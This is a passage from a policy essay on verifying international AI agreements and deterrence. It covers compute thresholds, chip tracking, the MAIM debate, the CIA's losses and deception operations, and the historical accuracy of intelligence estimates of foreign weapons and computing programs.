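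An AI agreement modelled on SALT I would therefore limit large data centres, and its effectiveness would depend on the limit it set. Koopmanschap and Barten collected proposals that would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1,000 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed, they would reach the lower threshold in 29 days, in a building that satellites would probably miss. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the upper threshold. National technical means could plausibly help enforce the upper threshold, but not the lower one.

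The strictest of these proposals would also require governments to monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size is about 1/600 the size of the smallest facilities satellites can reliably find, so inspectors would depend on honest declarations and on tracking chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip is tracked, analysts only have to search for hidden clusters once, when the agreement begins. Any chips they missed then could stay hidden indefinitely.

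Restrictions on research would be harder still to check, and Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that might help. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as automated reviews of their code, and five check how known chips are being used. Three try to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The other eight are for covert projects, and he lists them in order of priority:

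1. whistleblowers
2. intelligence on organisations and people already thought likely to break the rules
3. intelligence to find violators nobody yet suspects
4. interviews with researchers and officials
5. international search warrants and inspections
6. public warnings by leaders that secret projects are a serious offence
7. polygraphs and other lie detection
8. sting operations

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be the most effective of these. He would model rewards for whistleblowers on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family. A researcher in an authoritarian state would need more than money, because the government could punish relatives who stayed behind.

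Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at a site. Scher suggests a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse by the inspectors. But few people would admit to a secret project in front of the government that had ordered it. The convention also allows inspections of any site at short notice, but no member has ever used that power.

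Scher's ranking is informal, and he acknowledges that AI research appears harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programs. The Biopreparat case supports both his judgement that insiders are the best source and his worry that covert projects may not be found at all. If an agreement relied on whistleblowers, they might eventually expose a violation, but by then it could have gone on for years, which could be too long given how quickly AI moves.

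### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States could also try to stop each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no major power would let a rival be the only one to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and the rival, expecting this, might not start it.

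MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other in return. But MAIM relies on stopping a project early rather than retaliating afterwards. States would begin with espionage and could escalate to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities, and give rivals some view of what happens inside the centres.

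Each state has to know when its rival is getting close. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognise that this is difficult. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical problem, but "surveil rival AI projects" as an open-ended problem with no clear solution.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm could put a country ahead with the hardware it already has. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to notice, or from one of many laboratories that it wasn't watching.

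Overestimating or underestimating a rival's program could be very dangerous. In Arnold's example, American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage would then start a needless conflict. If the analysts instead missed a new kind of model, the United States might do nothing until it was too late. Each side would know that the other faced the same uncertainty, which could tempt both to strike first.

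In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Barnett work, raises a related problem with the line that states would forbid each other to cross. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as an example. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that developers might reach it gradually, with no single step that clearly justified an attack. MIRI also does not accept that threats could win the access needed for monitoring. A rival has little reason to fear punishment for crossing a line if nobody can see it cross, so the threat already depends on the access it is supposed to obtain. MIRI recommends drawing the line earlier, at chip production or at the concentration of chips in large data centres.

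Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. States would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, they argue, so it would be better to have agreed warnings and some transparency. They also argue that rivals would have time to act, because most projections allow months to years between automated research and superintelligence, and that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily.

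The first of these replies is a good reason to prefer MAIM to an unplanned race, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work, because deterrence requires a rival that believes it will be caught. The reply about timing depends on when the other side finds out. If automated research would lead to superintelligence in eight months and foreign analysts learned of it after five, they might spend a month checking the evidence and their government another month deciding, which would leave one month to act. If the research took two years, the same delays would matter much less.

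A project that needed 100,000 chips or more would be difficult to hide, which helps MAIM more than it would help a ban on research. Teague and colleagues are less confident than Hendrycks and Khoja that a state couldn't put one underground, though they didn't estimate the cost. The harder problem for MAIM is that the most dangerous project might be in a data centre everyone knew about, where satellites couldn't show what the chips were doing.

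## How can collection fail or be deceived?

A government must rely on people and on copied or intercepted records to learn what the chips in a known data centre are doing. The rival may catch an agent or feed him false material. Even a true report can mislead if the analyst misunderstands it or gets it after the facts have changed.

### The CIA's losses in China

In 2010 the CIA knew more about the inner workings of the Chinese government than it had in years, because it had recruited sources deep in the Beijing bureaucracy. By the end of the year their reports had begun to dwindle. The Irish Times' *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*, a 2017 New York Times investigation, reports that China killed at least a dozen CIA sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012. In total, China killed or jailed 18 to 20. Three officials said that one man was shot in the courtyard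 of a government building, in front of his colleagues.

A year later, Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) put the number executed at around 30. That figure includes people close to the sources, so the two counts may not cover the same group. Foreign Policy's informants also said that China eventually killed every source it had detained, which conflicts with the earlier account that some were imprisoned. Both articles rely on anonymous current and former American officials and agree that China destroyed the network, but the number of deaths remains uncertain.

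Investigators disagreed about the cause. Some suspected a former CIA officer, who pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to pass defence information to China and was sentenced to 19 years. His plea did not establish that he had betrayed the network, and former officials told Foreign Policy that he would not have known the sources' identities. Others blamed carelessness. Some FBI agents believed CIA officers had too often taken the same routes to the same meeting places, and former officials described a restaurant where Chinese intelligence had planted microphones and employed the waiters.

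The third suspected cause was the online system that the CIA used to communicate with its sources. The agency had brought the system from the Middle East, where its opponents were less capable. New sources, whom the CIA did not yet trust, used a temporary version that was supposed to be separate from the main one. A technical error connected the two, and tests by the FBI and the NSA confirmed that an expert with access to the temporary version could reach the main system. This would explain why Chinese officers moved so quickly and arrested the right people. It doesn't explain everything, because some of the exposed sources were not active users and China still needed a way into the temporary version. According to one former official, the investigators concluded that several failures had combined.

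A rival can also plant a false explanation for such losses. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) describes how the KGB sent the CIA a bogus volunteer in the 1980s as part of a campaign to protect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer spying for Moscow. An agency that accepts the wrong explanation may recruit new sources and lose them in the same way.

### Cameras, dossiers and travel limits

After the losses, CIA officers in China went back to older methods, including secret meetings in person. Those have become riskier too. During the pandemic, officers of the Ministry of State Security complained to contractors that the cameras in Beijing's embassy district were inadequate. According to memos described in The Boston Globe, they asked for an AI program that would instantly compile a dossier on anyone of interest from camera images, number plates, phone data and contacts, and analyse the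 person's habits. American officials said in 2023 that the ministry had such a system and used it to track American spies.

Nobody has published evidence of how accurate the system is, but it could be useful even if most of its alerts were wrong. Suppose 10,000 people regularly pass through the district and 20 of them are secretly meeting foreign intelligence officers. A program that flagged 90 percent of the 20, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, would produce about 118 names, 18 of them correct. The ministry could follow 118 people much more easily than 10,000.

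Travel records make false identities harder to maintain, because an officer posing as a salesman needs a history of trips and contacts that fits the job. Officers face this problem outside China too. *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, a report from the American policy group SCSP, predicts that American officers will work more often in countries where China has built the digital infrastructure and can use its own tools to expose them.

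Foreign services can still try to meet Chinese researchers at conferences abroad, but Beijing has reportedly been limiting their travel. In March 2025 it advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Officials choose people by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer, according to the version of the report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

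By September, some of their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). These accounts come from unnamed people, and it is unclear how many staff the limits cover. Separate, public rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

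A Chinese researcher who can't travel can't approach a foreign intelligence service abroad, as the Biopreparat defector Vladimir Pasechnik did. One who can travel but must leave family behind has a strong reason not to try. If officials approve travel only for people they trust, the researchers whom foreigners meet abroad will be unusually loyal, and some may have instructions about what to say.

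The policy also has drawbacks for China. Bloomberg warns that it could make recruitment harder and push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers. Those who left early could describe how a laboratory worked, but they would know little about its latest models. The list of restricted people would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it would show whose work Beijing considers most important.

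### SHOCKER and the false nerve agent

Operation SHOCKER, an American deception of Soviet military intelligence, ran for 23 years. The journalist David Wise, who reconstructed it from about 450 interviews, described it to C-SPAN in 2000. In 1959 the FBI arranged for an army sergeant, Joe Cassidy, to meet a Soviet officer at a Washington YMCA. The Soviets believed they had found Cassidy themselves, so they did not suspect a trap. Over the next 21 years he gave them about 45,000 pages of secret documents, all of which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved.

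Cassidy had gained Moscow's trust by passing on genuine secrets, and in the 1960s the Americans used that trust to mislead Soviet chemists. He was then working at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the army developed nerve agents. One of them, GJ, was deadly but too unstable to store in a weapon. The Joint Chiefs approved giving Moscow the formula, hoping that Soviet chemists would waste years and money trying to make it usable. The formula was for a real poison, so a Soviet chemist who tested a fresh sample would have found that it worked.

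Penguin Random House's description of Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000) suggests that the ploy "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. This appears to mean Novichok, which the Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed after working in the program's main laboratory. The claim is true only if Soviet chemists took up GJ and that work led to Novichok. Wise's interviews are good evidence of what the Americans sent and why, but showing its effect would require Soviet laboratory records. Even without the deception, the Soviet Union had a reason to develop nerve agents, since the United States was making them throughout the 1960s.

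American records might show whether anyone in Washington saw signs of an effect. The army first told Wise that it had no record of the operation, then admitted that it had a file but refused to release it. On the public evidence, the link to Novichok is possible but largely speculative.

### The false report of a secret germ weapons program

*Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes a deception with potentially worse consequences. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst who specialised in the Soviet Union, wrote that the Americans convinced Moscow they still had a secret biological weapons program after President Nixon had ended the real one. They did this, he wrote, through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the United States, and through other channels.

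Milton Leitenberg, a historian of Soviet biological weapons, gives a fuller chronology in slides for the University of Maryland (2013). From about 1965, the operation misled Moscow about which germs the United States was selecting as weapons. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, it spread the false story that a US program had survived. In mid-1971, while the two countries were negotiating arms treaties, the FBI briefed State Department officials. One of them alerted the National Security Council, and the operation ended.

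Ending the deception did not correct what Moscow had been led to believe. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historian of science Wellerstein (2012) asks who would have believed a retraction. An admission would also have exposed Polyakov.

The main reason to think the deception mattered is its timing. Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger program, which included Biopreparat, sometime between 1969 and 1971, and stepped up the work in 1973. Security officers told Soviet scientists that the Americans were doing the same, but never showed them evidence. Garthoff also found a reference to a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match American chemical and biological weapons, though he couldn't obtain the decree. It is weak evidence for the deception, because the United States had a biological weapons program in 1967 and Moscow could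 have learned of it from accurate reports.

Zilinskas (2016) offers a good rival explanation in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. He attributes much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted the state to pay for modern genetics. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after decades of government suppression, and a weapon was more likely to attract money than a medicine. Leitenberg found no mention of the American disinformation in the available Politburo papers or in accounts of the 1971 decision, and none of his informants had heard of it.

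That silence is only weak evidence against the claim, because Moscow has kept most of the relevant files closed and the scientists who later talked lacked the clearance to follow decisions at the top. Ovchinnikov's argument would also have been more persuasive to officials who already believed the Americans were cheating.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the program together, vary in how they describe the disinformation's effect. One passage, quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggests that it "may have led to" a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Another, in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, says only that it may have reinforced what Soviet leaders already believed. The second claim fits the evidence better, because there is fairly good evidence that the Americans sent the false reports but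 only circumstantial evidence that the reports changed a Soviet decision.

A government could try either kind of deception with AI. To imitate GJ, it could feed a rival a training method that works in small experiments but fails in large ones, so that the rival would have to spend a fortune on computing to discover the flaw. To imitate Polyakov's story, it could plant a false report of a secret breakthrough, which might frighten the rival into a larger program of its own.

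### Sources who repeat rumours

Most people inside a secret project know only part of it. Vector, the Soviet virus institute, had 4,200 staff, but according to the University of Maryland slides, only 30 were cleared to know that its work was for offensive weapons. The institutes told the public that they did civilian research, and told employees who learned that this was incomplete that the secret work was defensive. A source who knew only the second story would have sounded convincing because he was revealing real secret work, but he would have been wrong about its purpose.

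Some staff guessed the truth anyway. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for. But an analyst can't give even a correct guess the same weight as a document.

Senior defectors also pass on hearsay. Pasechnik described a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov urged the Soviet leadership to apply modern biology to weapons. He had never read it and knew its contents from friends at the Academy of Sciences. His account may well be accurate, but it is evidence of what Ovchinnikov's colleagues said about the memorandum. Similarly, an engineer who reports that a new AI model can run a research project may have watched it do so, read the results or heard about it from a colleague, and a short intelligence report could easily leave out how the engineer knew.

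### Analysts who misread the evidence

Suppose an intruder copies a table showing that an unreleased model scored 90 percent on a set of difficult programming problems, with the heading "pass@64". The heading means that the model had 64 attempts at each problem and needed only one success. An analyst who ignored it would report, misleadingly, that the model solves nine problems in ten.

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴, so a result of 90 percent corresponds to a p of about 3.5 percent. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the model might solve some almost every time and others almost never. The table alone can't show that the model is reliable. A company that can check answers automatically might still find the model very useful, but one that needs the right answer the first time would not.

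Intelligence agencies have trouble hiring people who would notice when collected material is misleading. The Special Competitive Studies Project reports that the agencies can't match what private companies pay AI specialists, and that security rules exclude many qualified applicants who have lived in China. Some of those applicants would be especially good at judging a Chinese laboratory's internal documents.

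### A report that takes four months to confirm

Suppose that on 1 March a source learns that a rival's best model succeeds in 40 percent of its attempts at an important task. He can't meet his contact for three weeks, and translating the report and protecting his identity take another two. The agency then looks for a second source and asks specialists to review the claim. It sends the president the confirmed figure on 1 July, four months after the source learned it.

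CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models gives a rough idea of how much could change in four months. It implies that the best American models' odds of solving a given task rose more than twelvefold in about eight months. If the rival improved at the same steady rate, its odds would rise by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of twelve, in four months.

A 40 percent success rate means odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 3.5 gives 7 to 3, or a 70 percent success rate. The agency would have confirmed a figure that was correct in March but badly wrong by July. If confirmation had taken two weeks, the same calculation would give a rate of about 44 percent, which is probably close enough to 40 percent for most decisions.

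Actual progress is less regular than this. The rival might have finished no new model in those four months, or one that doubled the gain. Analysts should give the test date with the score, and add a separate forecast of what the model can do now. Other facts change more slowly, so a report on who approves large training runs might still be accurate a year later.

### Reducing the errors

Independent sources offer some protection against lies and rumours. Suppose analysts think a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that a source would report it 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. One report raises the chance to 50 percent, and a second, independent report raises it to 80 percent. If the second source is only repeating what he heard from the first, the chance stays at 50 percent.

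It is hard to establish that sources are independent, and a deceiver can make them appear so. The Americans passed their false story about germ weapons through several channels, so a Soviet analyst who compared the channels could have found that they agreed. Combining different kinds of source helps, because a rival would have to falsify its own records as well as control an agent. But each new human source takes time to recruit and is another person the rival may imprison or kill.

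Technical reviewers can catch mistakes like the one about the 64 attempts, but they have to see the original material, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak that identifies the source. SCSP recommends letting specialists move between companies and government, and argues that agencies have become too preoccupied with avoiding security risks. Such moves would bring current knowledge into government, but people who returned to an AI company would know a competitor's secrets. Clearing more applicants with experience of China would improve the reviews but also give Chinese intelligence more chances to place someone inside.

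Analysts can also decide in advance what would prove a report false. If a source claims that a laboratory will begin a huge training run in May, analysts can check in June whether its chips are still serving customers. If the source supplies a new training method, engineers can try it. However, a fair test of a method might require thousands of chips, and SHOCKER was meant to make a rival spend its resources in this way. A failed prediction may mean only that the laboratory changed its plans, so a strict test will sometimes discredit an honest source.

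All of these checks take time, so the information is older when officials receive it. An agency can send an early version marked as unconfirmed and correct it later, but officials may act on the first version and ignore the correction. They may also treat an unchecked source as a proven one, as American officials did with Curveball, an Iraqi who invented an account of mobile germ weapons laboratories before the 2003 war. How much checking a report needs therefore depends on what it will be used for. An unconfirmed warning may justify a company inspecting its own security, which does little harm if the warning is wrong. A government considering sabotage of a foreign data centre would need much better evidence, even if collecting it took months.

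## How accurate have intelligence estimates of foreign technology been?

Researchers have checked the accuracy of estimates of foreign technology mostly for nuclear weapons, because American agencies have been judging foreign bomb programs since the 1940s and have released many of the old documents. Their counts differ on how often the agencies were wrong and on whether the agencies usually overestimated or underestimated foreign programs.

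### Counting estimates of nuclear programs

The best-known count, *Misestimation* (2014) by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, suggests a poor record. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states that may have tried to develop nuclear weapons and concluded that the United States had overestimated their programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. *Weapons grade*, Koch's article in a University of Chicago magazine, reports that Montgomery's tally in 2010 was nine overestimates among the 16 countries, or 56 percent. The nine included Libya, North Korea and Iran.

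Montgomery and Mount mainly blamed policy for the errors, though they thought that culture and organisation also contributed. American warnings about a secret North Korean uranium program grew more ominous in the early 2000s, just as Washington's policy hardened. Montgomery thought the estimates were following the policy, and he doubted the uranium claim. But in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. The plant makes it less certain that the United States had overestimated the program, though it doesn't prove that the earlier warnings had the timing right. Alarming intelligence could also have hardened the policy.

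Alexander Bollfrass, who compared Cold War records from several countries, came to almost the opposite conclusion. He reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that American and British estimates of nuclear programs were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European services were wrong in half of theirs. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent of those he could test were correct. The agencies did badly in the late 1950s and well in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from their early failures.

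Much of this disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counted. Montgomery gave one verdict per country, while Bollfrass and Miller scored individual estimates, and agencies write many estimates about countries that are far from having a bomb. If 95 out of 100 estimates concerned countries without a weapons program, an agency that always answered "no program" would be right 95 percent of the time but would miss every country that had one.

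Estimates can be hard to score even for a single country. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass reviewed American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American agencies thought India would probably decide to develop weapons within a few years and could have about a dozen by 1970. India had no such arsenal until about 1990. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India exploded its first nuclear device five years and four months later. The prediction was literally correct, but it would have badly misled any minister who relied on it. After the explosion, analysts expected India to build weapons sooner than it did.

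Bollfrass found that the agencies usually described existing capabilities accurately but had much more trouble with intentions. More information about intentions did not reliably help. Before 1974, American and British analysts assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, although India had openly said that it considered a "peaceful" underground explosion permissible. The assessments also had gaps on capabilities. Argentina's president announced a secret uranium enrichment plant in November 1983, and none of the earlier assessments Bollfrass found had mentioned it. The CIA claimed in 1985 to have known about the plant since 1981. A former Argentine official says his side had misled an American attaché with a camouflaged tour.

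Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate when a nuclear program was large and complex, produced civilian energy or relied heavily on imports, and more accurate when international inspectors visited. These findings suggest that a rival's AI program may be hard to estimate accurately. China's AI industry, for example, is large, mostly civilian and partly dependent on foreign chips, and no inspectors visit it.

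### How well analysts forecast politics

The best evidence that intelligence analysts can forecast well comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts rated the probability of each forecast on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, they gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Experts from outside the analysts' unit later judged whether each event had happened. If any probability above one half counts as a prediction that the event would happen, 94 percent of the forecasts were right.

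Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which takes the stated probabilities into account:

B = (1/N) × Σ(fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability an analyst gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so a lower average is better. The Canadians averaged 0.074. A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of all events in the set that happened, would have scored 0.240.

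The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts' probabilities became more accurate when moved closer to 0 or 100 percent, so that 75 percent became 90 and 25 percent became 10. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes warned other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts.

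These results may make the analysts look somewhat more accurate than they were, because Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that relied on words such as "could" or "might", as well as the one-fifth of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were unclear. But when they treated the "could" and "might" forecasts as giving a 50% chance, the Brier score rose only to 0.097. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they examined a larger set of forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. These used words such as "likely" instead of numbers, and the analysts were again accurate but underconfident.

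Security officials in general seem to have the opposite fault. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested about 2,000 of them and found widespread overconfidence, which two minutes of training significantly reduced. The Canadian analysts may have differed because they were writing about regions they knew and had to defend each forecast to a manager, though the two groups also answered different questions.

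The Canadian results may not carry over to technology, for several reasons. The forecasts covered about a year at most, while a forecast about a weapon or a new kind of computer may cover five or ten. Wars, coups and elections have happened many times, so analysts have some idea how common they are, but nobody knows how often a laboratory automates its own research. A technical forecast can also be wrong because an experiment failed, which even the researchers running it couldn't have predicted. Analysts may also disagree about the outcome. If a fifth of ordinary political forecasts were too ambiguous to score, the share would probably be higher for forecasts about whether a rival has reached AGI.

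### The Soviet bomb and the bomber gap

On 20 September 1949 a CIA memorandum gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August. An American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September, and government scientists had concluded that it probably came from a Soviet bomb. The memorandum's drafters nevertheless repeated a forecast that the CIA had been using since at least July 1948. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

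Counting from August 1945, when the United States showed that an atomic bomb would work, the Soviet Union took four years to build one, while the CIA had estimated almost eight. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to take 20 years, and Truman thought they would never build one. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior scientists, had warned in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years.

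Groves had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, and American analysts thought a shortage would slow the Soviet project. But Soviet troops had seized about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia provided much more. The analysts also didn't know how much Fuchs had told Moscow. The historian Vince Houghton thinks organisation mattered more. According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that American atomic intelligence succeeded against Nazi Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and failed against the Soviet Union because it was no longer centralised. His comparison has a serious weakness, because Allied troops could enter German laboratories and read the files, which they couldn't do in the Soviet Union.

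A few years later, American analysts made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet. In July 1955, Western attachés near Moscow saw what looked like 28 new long-range bombers, known as Bisons. According to the usual account, ten had flown past, circled back out of sight and returned with eight more, so there were only 18. By 1956, American analysts were forecasting that the Soviets would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960. The actual fleet was probably between 150 and 200.

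A small miscount becomes a much larger error when someone projects it into the future. Suppose an analyst knew that the Soviets had ten Bison bombers one year and counted 28 the next. If the fleet kept growing 2.8-fold each year, it would reach about 1,700 in four more years. With the correct count of 18, the same method gives about 190. American analysts instead relied mainly on the size of Soviet aircraft factories and assumed that the factories would go on to build bombers in large numbers.

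Soviet factories could perhaps have built as many Bison bombers as American intelligence predicted, but Soviet leaders chose to spend more on missiles, partly because the Bison couldn't reach most American targets and return. The U-2 spy plane's first flights over the Soviet Union, in July 1956, photographed nine bomber bases and found no Bisons, according to the CIA's history of the plane by Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach. The agencies overestimated Soviet forces again in the missile gap of the late 1950s, then began underestimating Soviet missiles. The American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that the underestimates lasted much longer than the overestimate had.

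### Soviet cybernetics and Japan's Fifth Generation

There are two fairly close precedents in computing. The first was an American scare over Soviet cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations use feedback to control themselves. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes it in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009). In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a program that promised to use computers widely in factories and economic planning, and the CIA set up a branch to study Soviet cybernetics. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might be running whole industries with computers that could teach themselves.

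Soviet scientists did want something like this. Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a national network of computer centres to collect economic data and help manage the economy. But government departments fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full plan. Ministries built their own systems instead, many of which couldn't exchange data. The armed forces had more success with networks for air and missile defence, so American fears about Soviet computing were better founded for the military than for the economy.

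Much of the evidence behind the CIA's alarm was public. The agency's analysts were reading a party program, scientific journals and speeches by people who wanted money for computers. These sources accurately described what Soviet enthusiasts hoped to build. A well-placed official in Moscow could have told the CIA that the departments whose cooperation Glushkov needed were blocking him, which would have been more useful to know.

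The scare over Japan began in October 1981, when Japan publicly presented plans at a Tokyo conference for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The trade ministry opened a research institute for the ten-year project in 1982. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which had a budget of about £350 million. The Pentagon's research agency started its own Strategic Computing program, partly in response to Japan and partly because it wanted such machines for military use.

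The Japanese institute built working computers with hundreds of processors, and by its own account they roughly reached the lower end of its target speed for logical reasoning. But the machines could not hold ordinary conversations, and few people outside the project had a use for them. By the time the main project ended in 1992, ordinary commercial computers had improved so much that specialised machines offered little advantage. Japanese companies had lent researchers to the project but left the government to pay for it, a public sign that they had doubts.

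Western governments could learn what Japan was planning with little need for spies, but they didn't know whether the plan would work, and neither did the Japanese researchers. A secret source at the institute might have reported growing doubts by the late 1980s, but in 1982 would probably have shared the optimism expressed in the brochures.

### Why the same mistakes recur

Analysts often extrapolate from few observations because a laboratory may release only two or three major models a year. Suppose tests put a rival eight months behind in January and six months behind in July. Analysts who extend that trend in a straight line will predict that the rival catches up 18 months after July. But if each measurement could be wrong by two months, the gap might have grown from six months to eight. More tests in July would make that month's estimate more precise, but analysts would still have only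 two points in time.

When analysts know little about a rival, they tend to assume that it works the way their own side does. Bollfrass suggests that American analysts overemphasised security threats in explaining India's behaviour because they had their own competition with the Soviet Union in mind. British and American analysts had largely the same raw intelligence on Soviet missiles, but their different assumptions led to different forecasts. The British forecasts were better for intercontinental missiles but poor for shorter-range ones. If scarcity has forced a Chinese laboratory to use its chips more efficiently than American laboratories do, an American analyst who assumes equal efficiency could underestimate the laboratory.

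Analysts also mistake plans for results, as they did with Soviet cybernetics. The targets in China's AI+ plan are better evidence of what officials want than of what factories will do.

According to *Watching the Bear*, a CIA history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, analysts sometimes deliberately hedged towards the most plausible worst case. They reasoned that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much protection. An official who didn't know about this hedge might add his own safety margin, and the government would then prepare for a threat that neither he nor the analysts thought likely.

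### Hindsight and missing records

People who know how a story ended find it hard to judge what others could have known earlier. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the likelihood of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. A historian who knows that Glushkov's network failed may likewise see the CIA's concern as foolish, although in 1962 the Soviet government had recently put the first satellite and the first person into space.

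A forecast that turned out wrong may still have been useful. Predictions in the early 1960s that many countries would soon have nuclear weapons helped persuade the United States to push for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the treaty stopped some of those countries, the forecasts look like overestimates partly because governments acted on them. Researchers can't determine how many countries it stopped, because they can't observe what would have happened without it.

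The publicly available documents are not a fair sample either. Bollfrass found no public American assessment of India's nuclear program from between 1974 and June 1981, and West Germany has not released its 1972 study of the program. Agencies may withhold a successful estimate because it would reveal a source, or an unsuccessful one because it is embarrassing. But inquiries force agencies to release records of major failures, such as the estimates of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, while records of routine successes remain unreleased. Nobody outside the agencies can say whether the available documents make the estimates look more or less accurate than they were overall.

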